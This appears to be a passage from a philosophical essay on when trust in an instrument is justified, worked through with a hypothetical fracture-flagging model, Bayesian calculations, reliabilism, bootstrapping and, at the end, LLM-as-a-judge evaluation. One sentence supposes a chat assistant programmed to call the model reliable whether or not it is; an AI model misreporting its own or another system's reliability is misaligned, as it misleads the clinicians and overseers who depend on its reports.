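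Silins's distinction applies to any kind of justification, but he doesn't use it to defend instruments. He introduces the view he opposes by comparing experience to a gas gauge, which gives a driver justification only together with background information that it isn't malfunctioning, and he denies that experience is like this. Kung's reply does apply to instruments, since nothing in it is specific to experience. It would allow a flag to count as a reason to reject the possibility of a false alarm even as the probability of one rises from 4% to 17%. But a doctor who gave the flag as her reason would be like someone who is sure a painting isn't a perfect forgery of the Mona Lisa because it looks exactly like the Mona Lisa, as a perfect forgery also would.

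Probability theory by itself allows Ana to treat the flag like an experience of a fracture and raise her credence in p directly. Miller's point that the theory doesn't determine which credence changes first applies to her too. But she would still have to decide how far to raise it. A flag from a model that is right 95% of the time looks the same on the screen as one from a program that picks its labels at random. If Ana responds to both in the same way, she will often be badly wrong when the flag comes from the random program, and she can respond differently only because of something she believes about the models.

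### When the reliability is unknown

Suppose that Ben wants to work out what a flag should do to his credence in a fracture, and that the model is right with probability r, both when there is a fracture and when there isn't. He knows that 20% of patients have one. Then:

Pr(p|e) = 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r))

If Ben isn't sure what r is, he can use its expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. For a single X-ray, nothing else about his uncertainty matters, provided that his view of the model doesn't depend on whether this patient has a fracture.

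| Expected reliability | Credence in a fracture after a flag | After a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.725 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

If Ben thinks every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely, his expected value for r is 0.5, and the flag shouldn't change his credence. If he assumes that nobody sells a model that does worse than chance, and so spreads his credence evenly between 0.5 and 1, his expected value is 0.75 and a flag takes him only to 0.43. He would also need some reason for that assumption. If Carla also started out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then found that the model was right on 285 of her 300 X-rays, her expected value for the next similar X-ray would be about 0.947. A flag would then take her credence to about 0.82.

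Now suppose Ben thinks the clinic is equally likely to have installed a model that is right 95% of the time or one that flags X-rays by coin toss. If each model read 1,000 X-rays, the good model would flag 230, of which 190 show a fracture, and the coin-toss model would flag 500, of which 100 do. Together, 290 of their 730 flags would be right, so a flag brings Ben's credence in a fracture to only 0.40. It also lowers his credence that the clinic has the good model from 0.50 to 0.32, because 500 of the 730 flags come from the coin-toss model. A clearance raises that credence to 0.61, because the good model clears 770 X-rays and the coin-toss model clears 500.

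So a single label can change Ben's view of the model before anyone checks the bone, but only because he already knows how common fractures are and how often each kind of model flags an X-ray. He also can't expect the next label to make him more confident in the model. It has a 36.5% chance of being a flag, which would lower his credence to 0.32, and a 63.5% chance of being a clearance, which would raise it to 0.61. On average, his credence will stay at 0.50.

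A Bayesian who becomes confident in a fracture because of a flag therefore needs some expectation about the model's reliability. With fractures at 20%, the expected reliability has to be above 0.8 before a flag makes a fracture more likely than not. This requirement is a stronger reason than White's inequality to think that trust in an instrument must come first, because it concerns how often the model is right and can't be met just by flags being rare. But it doesn't show where the expectation has to come from. Ben could set his expected value at 0.95 for no reason, and his credences would still be coherent. The laws of probability imply that he can't be confident in a fracture because of the model's flag while expecting the model to do no better than chance, but they don't imply that an expectation is justified only if there is evidence for it. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, for instance,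 Wright (2007) considers a rational warrant for accepting such presuppositions that isn't based on evidence, which he calls entitlement. An externalist can add that coherent credences aren't what makes Ana's belief justified.

### When the reader and the model disagree

A radiologist looks at an X-ray and concludes that the wrist is not broken, but the model flags a fracture. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own judgements, like those of others, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. If they should, he writes, it would appear that nobody can reasonably trust her own conviction over someone else's without prior reason to think she is more likely to be right. He suggests on probabilistic grounds that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

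Whether the radiologist should stand by her verdict when the model disagrees depends partly on how common fractures are. Suppose that she and the model are each right 95% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that 400 of 2,000 patients have a fracture. The model will flag 380 of the 400, and she will miss 19 of those. It will also flag 80 of the 1,600 patients without a fracture, and she will correctly clear 76 of those. So she will clear 95 X-rays that the model flags, and she will be right about 76 of them, or 80%. Because she and the model are equally reliable, their conflicting readings cancel out, and the probability of a fracture stays at the 20% base rate. She can therefore stand by her verdict without thinking that she is any better than the model. If she had seen a fracture and the model had cleared the X-ray, the probability of a fracture would also be 20%, and she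 should give up her verdict.

Her reliability can change this result. If she were right only 80% of the time, she would clear 76 of the 380 broken wrists that the model flags and 64 of the 80 unbroken ones. A wrist that the model flagged and she cleared would then have a 54% chance of being broken, so the model would be slightly more likely to be right. These figures also depend on their mistakes being independent. If the same blurry pictures tend to mislead both of them, knowing how often each is right isn't enough to work out the chance of a fracture when they disagree.

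The radiologist can reasonably treat the disagreement as evidence against the model if she has justification for her own accuracy. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and shares Ben's even odds between the good model and the coin-flipper. If the model flags an X-ray that she has cleared, her credence in the good model falls from 0.50 to 0.11. But if she merely assumes the 95%, she is testing the model against readings she has not justified trusting. Discussing disagreement between people, Kelly (2010) notes that track records bear most directly on who is more reliable, and that they are much easier to get in some fields, such as weather forecasting, than in others, such as metaphysics. X-ray reading is closer to weather forecasting in this respect, since the clinic can compare the radiologist's past readings and the model's labels with the same follow-up scans.

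## Is it enough that the model is in fact reliable?

The laws of probability don't determine what Ben should expect of the model. Process reliabilists think he may not need to expect anything, as long as his belief comes from a reliable process. Goldman set out the theory in 1979, and most later versions build on his.

### Goldman's two clauses

Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using words such as "justified", "evidence" or "good reason". He looked for the answer in what causes the belief. In one of his examples, Humperdink learns logic from Elmer Fraud, who teaches that any statement made of forty or more alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink has no reason to trust Fraud, but he applies the rule to such a statement and believes it. One of the alternatives happens to be "I exist", so the statement must be true whenever Humperdink believes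 it, but he doesn't notice this. His belief isn't justified, because it came from a bad rule.

Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are also bad causes of belief, while perception, memory and careful reasoning are good ones. Goldman's suggestion is that the bad causes often lead to false beliefs and the good ones mostly lead to true beliefs. He turns this into two clauses:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that doesn't take other beliefs as inputs.
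2. A belief is justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process that takes other beliefs as inputs, provided that those beliefs are themselves justified.

A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Reasoning should be judged by this standard because even excellent reasoning can lead to false conclusions from false premises.

Ana sees the word "fracture" on the screen and believes that the model has flagged the X-ray, which the first clause covers. She then infers from the flag that the wrist is broken, which the second clause covers. Her belief about the flag is justified, and 83% of flagged wrists are broken. If 83% is high enough, her belief about the wrist is justified too, even though she couldn't explain why. Goldman gives no minimum because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point. But he does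 say that more reliable processes produce better justified beliefs, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified than someone who glimpses it in the distance. By the same reasoning, a doctor is better justified in believing a clearance than a flag.

Goldman concedes in a note that the second clause has a weakness, since each step in a chain may be reliable while the whole chain is not. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each independently right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that one could strengthen the clauses.

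He also counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of the process, though with some hesitation. The model is therefore not part of Ana's process, but it still affects how often that process gives her true beliefs. If someone replaced the model overnight with a program that flags X-rays by coin toss, nothing in Ana's head would change, but only 20% of her flag-based beliefs would be true. Some reliabilists also look outside the believer's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Sanford Goldberg's view that when someone believes what another person tells her, her justification depends partly on how reliable that person's thinking was. Goldberg is writing about human informants, but a reliabilist could say the same about models.

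### Evidence the believer ignores

The two clauses give the wrong result when someone ignores good evidence against a belief. Goldman imagines that Jones's parents tell him he had amnesia at seven and that almost all his memories of that year are false. They have made this up, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. A reliable process produced these beliefs, but Goldman thinks Jones isn't justified in holding them.

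One fix is to require that the believer also be justified in believing that her process is reliable. Goldman can't put this requirement in his first clause, because the requirement uses the word "justified". He considers requiring instead that she have a reliably formed belief that her process is reliable. But animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, and Goldman thinks they surely have justified beliefs. He also finds the motivation for the requirement puzzling. If a reliable origin isn't enough to justify Ana's belief about the wrist, it's unclear why adding a second belief with a reliable origin, this time about the model, would help.

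Goldman instead adds the condition that the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief if she had used it. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have stopped believing his memories.

If the clinic's director could have tested the model and didn't, she fails this condition only if the test would have changed her belief. A test that confirmed a good model would not have changed it. If the model is bad, a test probably would have, but her belief already came from an unreliable process. So the condition makes a difference only when the model is good and the test would have gone badly. Suppose she would have tried the model on ten X-rays and rejected it if it got two or more wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time would fail this test about 9% of the time. It would be strange if bad luck in a test that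 never took place could make her belief unjustified.

Goldman avoids this result by not counting the gathering of new evidence as an "available" process. Available processes are ones such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it. So a test the director never ran doesn't count against her, but a report about the old scanner that she read in March and hasn't thought about since may well. She may still be to blame for not testing. Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, points out that failing to gather evidence reflects badly on what a person did, but not necessarily on her belief.

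Even on this narrower reading, the condition has trouble with defeaters that have themselves been defeated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A doctor whose technician retracts his warning about the old scanner could still have believed the warning and ignored the correction. Believing what technicians say is a reliable process, and it would have led her to drop her original belief. Taken literally, Goldman's condition isn't met, even though the correction has restored her justification.

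### The case for reliabilism

Reliabilism explains how young children can have justified beliefs, since their eyesight is reliable and they need no theory of it. It also stops the regress that threatens the prior-justification requirement. If everything Carla's test relied on is reliable, she can be justified in believing what she learned from the test without first showing that it is reliable. She also doesn't have to rule out that she is dreaming the whole test, as long as her beliefs in fact come from reliable processes.

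The theory also allows for forgetting. If Carla still believes a year later that the model is reliable, but no longer remembers how she found out, Goldman would say that her memory has preserved her justification. Her justification is harder to explain if only her present state of mind counts, because that no longer includes the test results.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, extends reliabilism to the credences people have before they get any evidence. He points out that someone who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese can have perfectly coherent credences, so justification must require more than coherence. He proposes that initial credences are justified if they tend to be accurate across situations relevantly like the believer's own. A similar standard could apply to Ben if he expects, for no reason, that the model will be right 95% of the time.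 His expectation could be justified without evidence if clinics like his nearly always have models that good, but not if they mostly have models that guess at random.

This makes justification easy to get, perhaps too easy, since the same clauses seem to let Ana bootstrap to the conclusion that the model is reliable. But many philosophers think reliabilism goes wrong before that point.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

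BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, satisfies Goldman's first clause, because his power is reliable, yet many people agree with BonJour that his belief is unjustified.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, Mr Truetemp, is closer to the clinic because it involves a device. Truetemp doesn't know that a small computer implanted in his brain measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He believes, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable. Other philosophers use the case to argue that his belief isn't justified either. Ana also has no idea whether the device she relies on works well, though it does. If Truetemp isn't justified, it is hard to see why she would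 be.

Some replies question the verdicts. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's answers about Truetemp depended on which other cases they had considered first. They were less willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge than if they read his case first. This is a reason not to let the example decide the matter, though it doesn't show which answer is right. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that the description omits too much, so readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour's arguments rest on a highly questionable conception of what it takes to believe rationally and responsibly.

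Other replies accept that Norman is not justified and change the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Juan Comesaña's version, which requires the belief to rest on some evidence. Norman has no evidence for his belief that the President is in New York. Ana has the flag, so Comesaña's requirement could exclude Norman without excluding her. Jack Lyons requires any belief not based on inference to come from a system that, like eyesight, developed through learning and innate constraints. Norman's power seems more like the result of an accident or a prank. Lyons's requirement doesn't apply to Ana, because she infers from what she sees on the screen that the wrist is broken.

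Goldman later suggested that Norman may have some initial justification, which a defeater then removes. This reply could also count against Ana. If she has seen other medical programs fail, she has evidence that should make her hesitate and might have led her to drop her belief if she had thought about it. In that case she isn't justified, even though she has never asked herself whether this model is reliable. On this view, Ana can be justified only if she knows nothing that casts doubt on programs like the one she is using.

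In another later paper, Goldman suggests that people judge these cases using mental lists of processes they consider reliable and unreliable. They call a belief justified if it came from a process on the reliable list or one much like it. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people consider unreliable. If he is right, judgements about Ana will vary with people's experience of software. Someone used to good diagnostic programs may call her belief justified, while someone used to bad ones may compare her to Norman. Neither reaction would be much evidence of whether this model's reliability is enough to justify her belief.

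### Which process counts?

Reliability is a property of general types of process, but the process behind any one belief belongs to many types. The model is right 95% of the time overall, while its flags are right 83% of the time and its clearances 99%. When Ana believes a flag, her process can be described as "believing the model" or as "believing its flags". If a justified belief had to come from a process that is right at least 90% of the time, she would be justified under the first description and unjustified under the second. This is the generality problem, which Goldman noticed in 1979 and Conee and Feldman later pressed against reliabilists in detail.

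Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve the problem. The process "believing this flag about this wrist today" produces only one belief, so it is right either 100% of the time or never. A belief would then be justified exactly when it is true.

Goldman tentatively suggests counting only processes that don't restrict what the belief is about. He wants to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, that process would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman thinks the resulting beliefs still wouldn't be justified. His restriction would also exclude the process of believing whatever the model says. That would leave something like believing whatever appears on a screen, and nobody knows how reliable that is.

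The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other proposals. One is to describe the process as ordinary people would. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The answers largely agreed, and people's estimates of the processes' reliability matched their judgements about whether the beliefs were justified. A nurse asked how Ana knows about the wrist would probably say "from the computer", which points to the 95% figure. Comesaña describes the process by the belief and the evidence it rests on. Ana's process would then be believing that a wrist is broken because of a flag, and such beliefs are right 83% of the time.

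Comesaña's description suits the clinic better. The 95% figure includes all 770 clearances, and how often those are right has little to do with whether Ana should believe a flag. Beddor gives a way of making this precise. He scores a way of responding to evidence by the average accuracy of the credences it produces, and holds that a credence is justified only if it comes from a process about as reliable as any the person is able to use. One common measure of a credence's accuracy is:

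accuracy = 1 − (truth value − credence)²

A claim's truth value is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A doctor who is 95% confident in every label the model gives will have an average accuracy of 0.953. A doctor who is 83% confident in flags and 99% confident in clearances will average 0.957. The difference is small, but it shows that treating the two labels differently is more reliable, and any doctor who can see the label can do so.

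Beddor's approach also suggests when to stop dividing processes into narrower types. Flags on pictures from the old scanner may be right less often than flags on pictures from the new one. But if Ana has no way to know which scanner took the picture, no process available to her can treat the two differently. The relevant figure for her is then the accuracy of flags in general, so a reliabilist who required 90% would have to say that she isn't justified, even though the model is right 95% of the time.

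### A careful test of a poor model

Reliabilism has a different problem when someone has excellent evidence about a bad model. Suppose the clinic once sent its archive of X-rays and follow-up scans to the model's developer, who trained the model on it. Carla doesn't know this, and all 300 X-rays in her test came from the archive. The model gets 285 of them right because it had the answers in training. On new patients it is right only 60% of the time, whether or not there is a fracture. Of 1,000 new patients, it flags 120 of the 200 with a fracture and 320 of the 800 without one, so only 27% of its flags are right.

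Carla tested the model carefully and believes its flags because of the result. Reliabilism seems to imply that she isn't justified, because believing this model's flags is an unreliable process. But she looks much better justified than Ana would be if Ana believed a flag from the same poor model without testing it.

In a more extreme version, the new evil demon problem, a demon gives people exactly the experiences we have, but nearly everything they believe about the world around them is false. Their eyesight is unreliable, yet they seem as justified as we are. Some reliabilists reply that perception only has to be reliable in the actual world, where there is no demon. This reply doesn't show that Carla is justified, because her model is unreliable in the actual world. Others judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. They could say that a leaked test isn't normal, but they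 would need an account of what is normal for testing models. A third reply is that the demon's victims are blameless but not justified, which many externalists also say about the doctor at the Covid hospital. Carla is blameless too, but her belief seems to have something else in its favour, since a person can be blameless simply because she knows no better.

Goldman's second clause may help Carla. She reasons from two beliefs, that the model is reliable and that it has flagged this X-ray. When both are true, the wrist usually is broken, so her reasoning is conditionally reliable. She believes the model is reliable because she generalised from a large test. If people who do this usually reach true conclusions, that belief is justified, and so is her belief about the wrist. But if the relevant process is the narrower one of generalising from a test whose answers were in the training data, neither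 belief is justified. Goldman says that conclusions from biased samples are less justified than conclusions from random or varied ones, which seems to favour the narrower description. But Carla had no way to tell that the answers to her test were in the training data. If we describe processes only by differences the believer can respond to, as seemed right for Ana and the two scanners, Carla can be justified as long as most tests like hers are sound. Reliabilists therefore don't have to call her unjustified, but their answer depends on how they solve the generality problem.

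### Being justified in thinking the method reliable

Weiner drops the requirement that the method actually be reliable. On his view, which he calls meta-reliabilism, a belief is justified if the person reached it by a method she would be justified in believing reliable, and nothing overrides this justification. His example is a woman whose watch stopped fifteen minutes ago without her noticing. It reads six o'clock, and she believes it is six. Her method is unreliable, but on the information she has, the watch is probably working, so her belief is justified. Weiner calls beliefs "warranted" if they come from methods that are in fact reliable. In the leaked-test case, Carla's belief is justified but not warranted.

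Reliabilists can object that warrant is more valuable, because warranted beliefs are more likely to be true. Weiner replies that if likelihood of truth were all that mattered, the best advice would be to believe only what is true, which nobody could follow without guessing. He gives the example of advice to a bowler. "Knock down all the pins" is certain to work if she does it, but she can't be sure of doing it, whereas she can always follow "Aim at the right side of the head pin," even though it may not work. Similarly, a standard that depends only on the information a person has is valuable even if meeting it sometimes leads to a false belief.

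Weiner argues that the best standard of this kind is to believe what is likely given one's information. To apply it to Carla, we can imagine everyone who could have exactly her information, including the result of 285 out of 300 and the flag in front of her. If few of them have a leaked test, then most have a good model and most of their flagged wrists are broken. The standard explains "justified" in terms of likelihood, so the definition isn't circular. It also avoids the generality problem, because we don't have to decide which method Carla used, only how likely a fracture is given what she knows.

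How likely a belief has to be depends on how much worse a false belief is than a missed truth. If avoiding a falsehood matters three times as much as gaining a truth, a belief has to be more than 75% likely, so a flag from the good model, which is 83% likely to be correct, is enough. If it matters nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90% and the flag is no longer enough.

Weiner's meta-reliabilism and the reliability principle in White's *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* both concern whether a person is justified in thinking her method reliable, and neither requires her to believe that it is. White's principle applies only to people who have considered the question, and it gives only a condition under which they lack justification. Meta-reliabilism applies to everyone and also gives a condition under which a belief is justified. It therefore applies to Ana, while White's principle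 does not, because she has never thought about whether the model is reliable. Under meta-reliabilism, her belief is unjustified even if the model is excellent, because nothing she knows makes it likely that the model is reliable.

Carla's justification is also less secure than it may look, because it depends on everything she knows, not just her test score. If she knew that the clinic had sent its archive to the developer, and that her 300 X-rays came from that archive, a leak might be quite likely given what she knew. She might then not be justified in believing the flags, even if she had never made the connection.

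## Can a model's own outputs show that it is reliable?

Carla needed expensive follow-up scans to test the model. The clinic already has thousands of the model's labels and would save money if they could show how reliable the model is. Philosophers have argued about this shortcut since around 2000, often using an example about a car.

### Roxanne and the colour cards

In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge. She has never checked the gauge and knows nothing about others like it, but whenever the needle points to "F", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the needle points to "F", so she infers that the gauge is right this time. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) has her do this ten days in a row. By the end, she believes that the gauge has a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable.

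White tells a similar story about eyesight. He imagines going through a long series of unlabelled colour cards. One looks red to him, so he judges it to be red, and the next looks green, so he judges it to be green. He concludes that every card looked the colour it really was, and that his colour vision must be excellent. He thinks most people find it absurd to suppose that this gives him any evidence about his colour vision. Yet many well-motivated theories seem to imply that such reasoning is sometimes legitimate.

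Every step Roxanne takes seems justified under reliabilism. Her belief about the tank comes from a reliable gauge, and her belief about the needle comes from reliable eyesight. The rest is deduction and induction, which reliabilists also count as good processes. But Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, points out that theories such as Pryor's dogmatism face the same problem, since they too have to explain what is wrong with the colour cards.

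Stewart Cohen calls knowledge from a source "basic" if the person has it before knowing that the source is reliable. Basic knowledge is impossible under his principle that a source yields knowledge only if one knows that it is reliable. Roxanne then doesn't know that the tank is full, because she doesn't know that the gauge is reliable, so she has nothing to build a record from. Altschul considers the principle too demanding if it covers every source, since young children would then know nothing by looking.

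### Can the reasoning be stopped later?

Someone might hope to let Ana believe the flags and still object when she concludes that the model is reliable. Barnett argues that this is harder than it looks. Adapted to the clinic, the reasoning he examines is:

1. Ana is justified in believing that this wrist is broken.
2. So she is justified in believing that the model was right about this wrist.
3. So she is justified in believing that the model has been right all day.
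4. So she is justified in believing that the model is reliable.

Suppose we accept the first claim and reject the second. Ana then believes that the model labelled the wrist "fracture" and that the wrist is fractured, but she isn't justified in believing that the label was correct. Yet she can't reasonably suspend judgement about whether it was correct, because she can see that its correctness follows from what she already believes.

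Rejecting the last step is no easier. A gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would get ten in a row correct about once in 10 million tries. If Roxanne believes her gauge got all ten right, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it works. Similarly, a program that labels X-rays by coin toss would get 20 in a row correct about once in a million tries.

The step from single labels to the whole day looks weaker, because small risks add up. A reader can be justified in believing each claim in a long book without being justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes. Barnett replies that a very reliable gauge can go a long time without a mistake. One that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of getting ten readings right in a row. The clinic's model is less reliable, with only a 36% chance of getting 20 labels right in a row. But Ana doesn't need to believe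 that every label was right. If she is on average 95% confident in each of 1,000 labels, she has to expect about 950 of them to be right, while a coin-tossing program would get only about 500. So she can't be that confident in the labels and also think that the model may well be tossing coins.

Barnett concludes that it is better to reject the first claim. On his view, Ana was never justified in believing the flag.

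### Why the record is worthless

Suppose the clinic's software keeps a log with one column for the model's label and another for the diagnosis. The software copies the label into the diagnosis column, and nobody corrects it. After 1,000 patients the two columns match 1,000 times, and the director reports 1,000 correct readings. The columns would match every time whether the clinic had the good model, with about 950 correct readings, or the coin-tosser, with about 500.

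Bayes' theorem shows how much the director should learn from a record:

Pr(good | record) / Pr(bad | record) = [Pr(good) / Pr(bad)] × [Pr(record | good) / Pr(record | bad)]

The last fraction measures how strongly the record favours a good model over a bad one. A perfect match between the columns was certain with either model, even across a thousand copied entries, so the fraction is 1/1 and the director's odds stay where they were. If Carla instead compares ten labels with scans and they all match, the fraction is about 613, because the good model had a 60% chance of getting all ten right and the coin-tosser about 0.1%. If she started with even odds, she should now be 99.8% confident that the clinic has the good model.

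A model's outputs can still be evidence against it, especially when the director compares them with something she knows from elsewhere. If she knows that only about 200 of the 1,000 patients should have a fracture, and the model has flagged 500, then something is wrong. She can also run the same X-ray through twice. If it comes back "fracture" once and "no fracture" once, one of the labels must be false. But passing these checks doesn't show much, because a program that flagged every fifth patient and reused its stored answers would pass both.

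### Asking the source about itself

We can also ask some sources whether they are reliable. Barnett calls this self-verification and distinguishes it from bootstrapping. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes.

Raymond's question, unlike Roxanne's record, could have had an unfavourable answer. The reply can therefore be weak evidence. Suppose there are only knights and fools, and a stranger is equally likely to be either. A knight would certainly say that he is a knight, and a fool would say so half the time. The probability that the stranger is a knight therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3:

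(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

If the stranger instead says that someone else is a knight, and that person was also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, the probability that the person is a knight is 3/4. The stranger's claim to be a knight himself is less credible because a fool who is mistaken about himself always claims to be a knight, while a fool who is mistaken about someone else may call a fool a knight or a knight a fool.

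Even this weak evidence can disappear. If the stranger might also be a knave, and all three types are equally likely, then after he says "yes" he is 40% likely to be a knight, 40% likely to be a knave and 20% likely to be a fool. The chance that his next answer will be right is still 50%. The clinic's model might also come with a chat assistant that answers questions about it. If the developer programmed the assistant to call the model reliable whether or not it is, the assistant's answer provides only as much evidence as the copied log.

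Barnett thinks Roxanne and Raymond make the same mistake. He accepts the prior-justification requirement for external sources, such as gauges and other people. Someone who doesn't meet this requirement isn't justified in believing such a source about anything, including its own reliability. By "prior" he means independent of the source's testimony, not earlier in time.

But the requirement isn't strong enough by itself. Barnett adapts a case from Jonathan Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, and that the two are equally likely. He therefore has prior justification to think it reliable. He treats each reading as certain, and after 100 days he concludes that the barometer is perfect. Carla could make a similar mistake. If she adds the log's 1,000 "correct" readings to the 285 out of 300 from her test, she gets 1,285 out of 1,300. The model's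 measured accuracy then rises from 95% to nearly 99%, even though no one has examined any more bones.

Barnett's stronger principle is that a person's credence in a source's output should equal how reliable she expects the source to be, if she has no other reason to favour one answer. On this principle, Charles should be 97.5% confident in each reading, which may be enough for belief but isn't certainty. Carla's confidence in the labels comes from her test, so the labels can't add to what the test showed.

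White's procedure with the colour cards could not have given an unfavourable result, whatever his colour vision was like. Barnett is inclined to exempt people's own faculties from the requirement, and he then expects no further problem with using a faculty to verify its own reliability. This exemption may explain why White can believe that a card is red, but it doesn't turn a series of such beliefs into a test of his eyesight.

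### Which diagnoses spare reliabilism?

Some philosophers accept the reasoning. James Van Cleve thinks the alternative is scepticism. Michael Bergmann suggests that people confuse whether an argument from a source's own record can persuade someone who already doubts the source with whether it can justify someone who has no doubts. He thinks it won't do the first but may still do the second. This does not count against reliabilism. But the clinic's log has a problem besides being unable to persuade Ben. It would have looked the same if coin tosses had decided the model's outputs, whether or not anyone had raised a doubt.

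Reliabilists could instead say that scoring a source against itself is a bad process, since it would rate every source as reliable, whether or not it is. This objection fits the spirit of reliabilism. But Roxanne's reasoning passes Goldman's test of conditional reliability, because when her beliefs about the tank are all true, her gauge usually is reliable. To fault her reasoning, a reliabilist has to assess the whole routine from the first reading to the conclusion, which raises the generality problem again.

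Weisberg offers a more direct way to block the last step. His rule, No Feedback, forbids people to treat conclusions they have drawn from their evidence as more evidence. Someone who has seen 100 black ravens can infer that the next one will be black, but she can't then count it as a 101st black raven and grow more confident about the 102nd. Roxanne's evidence is a list of needle positions, which doesn't by itself make it likely that the gauge works. Her beliefs about the tank come from that list, so they can't make it likely either. The rule also covers Charles, and Carla's 1,285 out of 1,300. A reliabilist can adopt the rule and still say that Ana is justified in believing each flag, but must then answer Barnett's argument against stopping at the last step.

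Fleisher's *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* revises reliabilism so that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that has also passed enough tests against the person's other methods. A method passes a test when it and another method produce the same belief, or beliefs that support each other, about how things are at a given time. People needn't run these tests deliberately or remember them. Most drivers meet the condition because they notice how much petrol goes in when the gauge reads "half", and would notice if the car stopped with the needle on "F". Roxanne has never compared her gauge with anything, so she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full, even if the gauge would have passed had she tested it.

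On this view, Ana isn't justified either unless she has later seen enough of the flagged patients to learn how their wrists turned out. If she has, she can be justified even if she has forgotten every case. The condition is therefore still externalist, but a reliable process is no longer enough for justification. The condition also seems to imply that a baby's first glimpse can't justify any belief, since her eyesight hasn't passed any tests yet.

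Altschul tries to keep basic knowledge without accepting bootstrapping. Following Tyler Burge, he separates entitlement from justification. Entitlement supports beliefs that a person doesn't infer from other beliefs, above all perceptual ones. It depends on whether perception reliably represents her normal environment, and she needn't be able to give or even recognise a reason. Beliefs that she infers from others need justification, which requires that she be able to recognise and assess her reasons. Altschul argues that if she uses "there is a red cube ahead" and "my experience represents a red cube" to infer that her experience is accurate, the support for the premises doesn't carry over to the conclusion.

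This preserves part of reliabilism for perception but little of it for models. Ana infers from the label that the wrist is broken, so on Altschul's account she needs a reason she can recognise for connecting the label to a break, and she has none. He therefore judges her as strictly as Barnett does, even though he rejects Barnett's requirement in the case of eyesight.

### When one model grades another

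The director might try to avoid the problem by having a second model read the same X-rays. Similarly, developers of language models often have another language model grade answers, because paying experts to grade thousands of them is slow and expensive. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most such systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times.

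Unlike a copy of the first model's outputs, a second model can disagree with the first, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either is reliable. Suppose they agree on 950 of 1,000 X-rays. Each might be right 95% of the time. Each might also be right only 60% of the time, if both are right on 575 X-rays, both are wrong on 375, and each is right on 25 of the 50 where they differ. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the models make the same mistakes, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

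The clinic can correct for a biased judge if it has some scans. It lets the judge grade the model on a large number of X-rays, checks a random sample against scans, and measures how far off the judge is on that sample:

estimated accuracy = judge's average score on the large set + average of (true score − judge's score) on the sample

For example, if the judge's score is 90.5% on both sets, and scans show that the model was right on 95% of the sample, the estimate is 90.5% + 4.5% = 95%.

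Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this kind of correction can save. Using the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. They prove that no unbiased method does better, if the labelled cases are a random sample and each score is either right or wrong. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 1/2 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels. With that judge, Carla's 300 scans give an estimate at most as precise as 600 would give without it, even if the judge grades a million X-rays.

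Shared mistakes reduce the benefit further. Suppose that the clinic's model and the judge are each right 95% of the time, so the model makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 X-rays. Their formula then gives:

| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge repeats | Score the judge gives the model | Mistakes per 1,000 that neither reveals | Most that 300 scans can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 90.5% | 2.5 | 543 scans |
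| 50% | 95% | 25 | 387 scans |
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 300 scans |

The last row is the copied log again. In the middle row, the judge's score is exactly right only because its errors cancel out, as it passes 25 of the model's wrong labels and fails 25 of the right ones.

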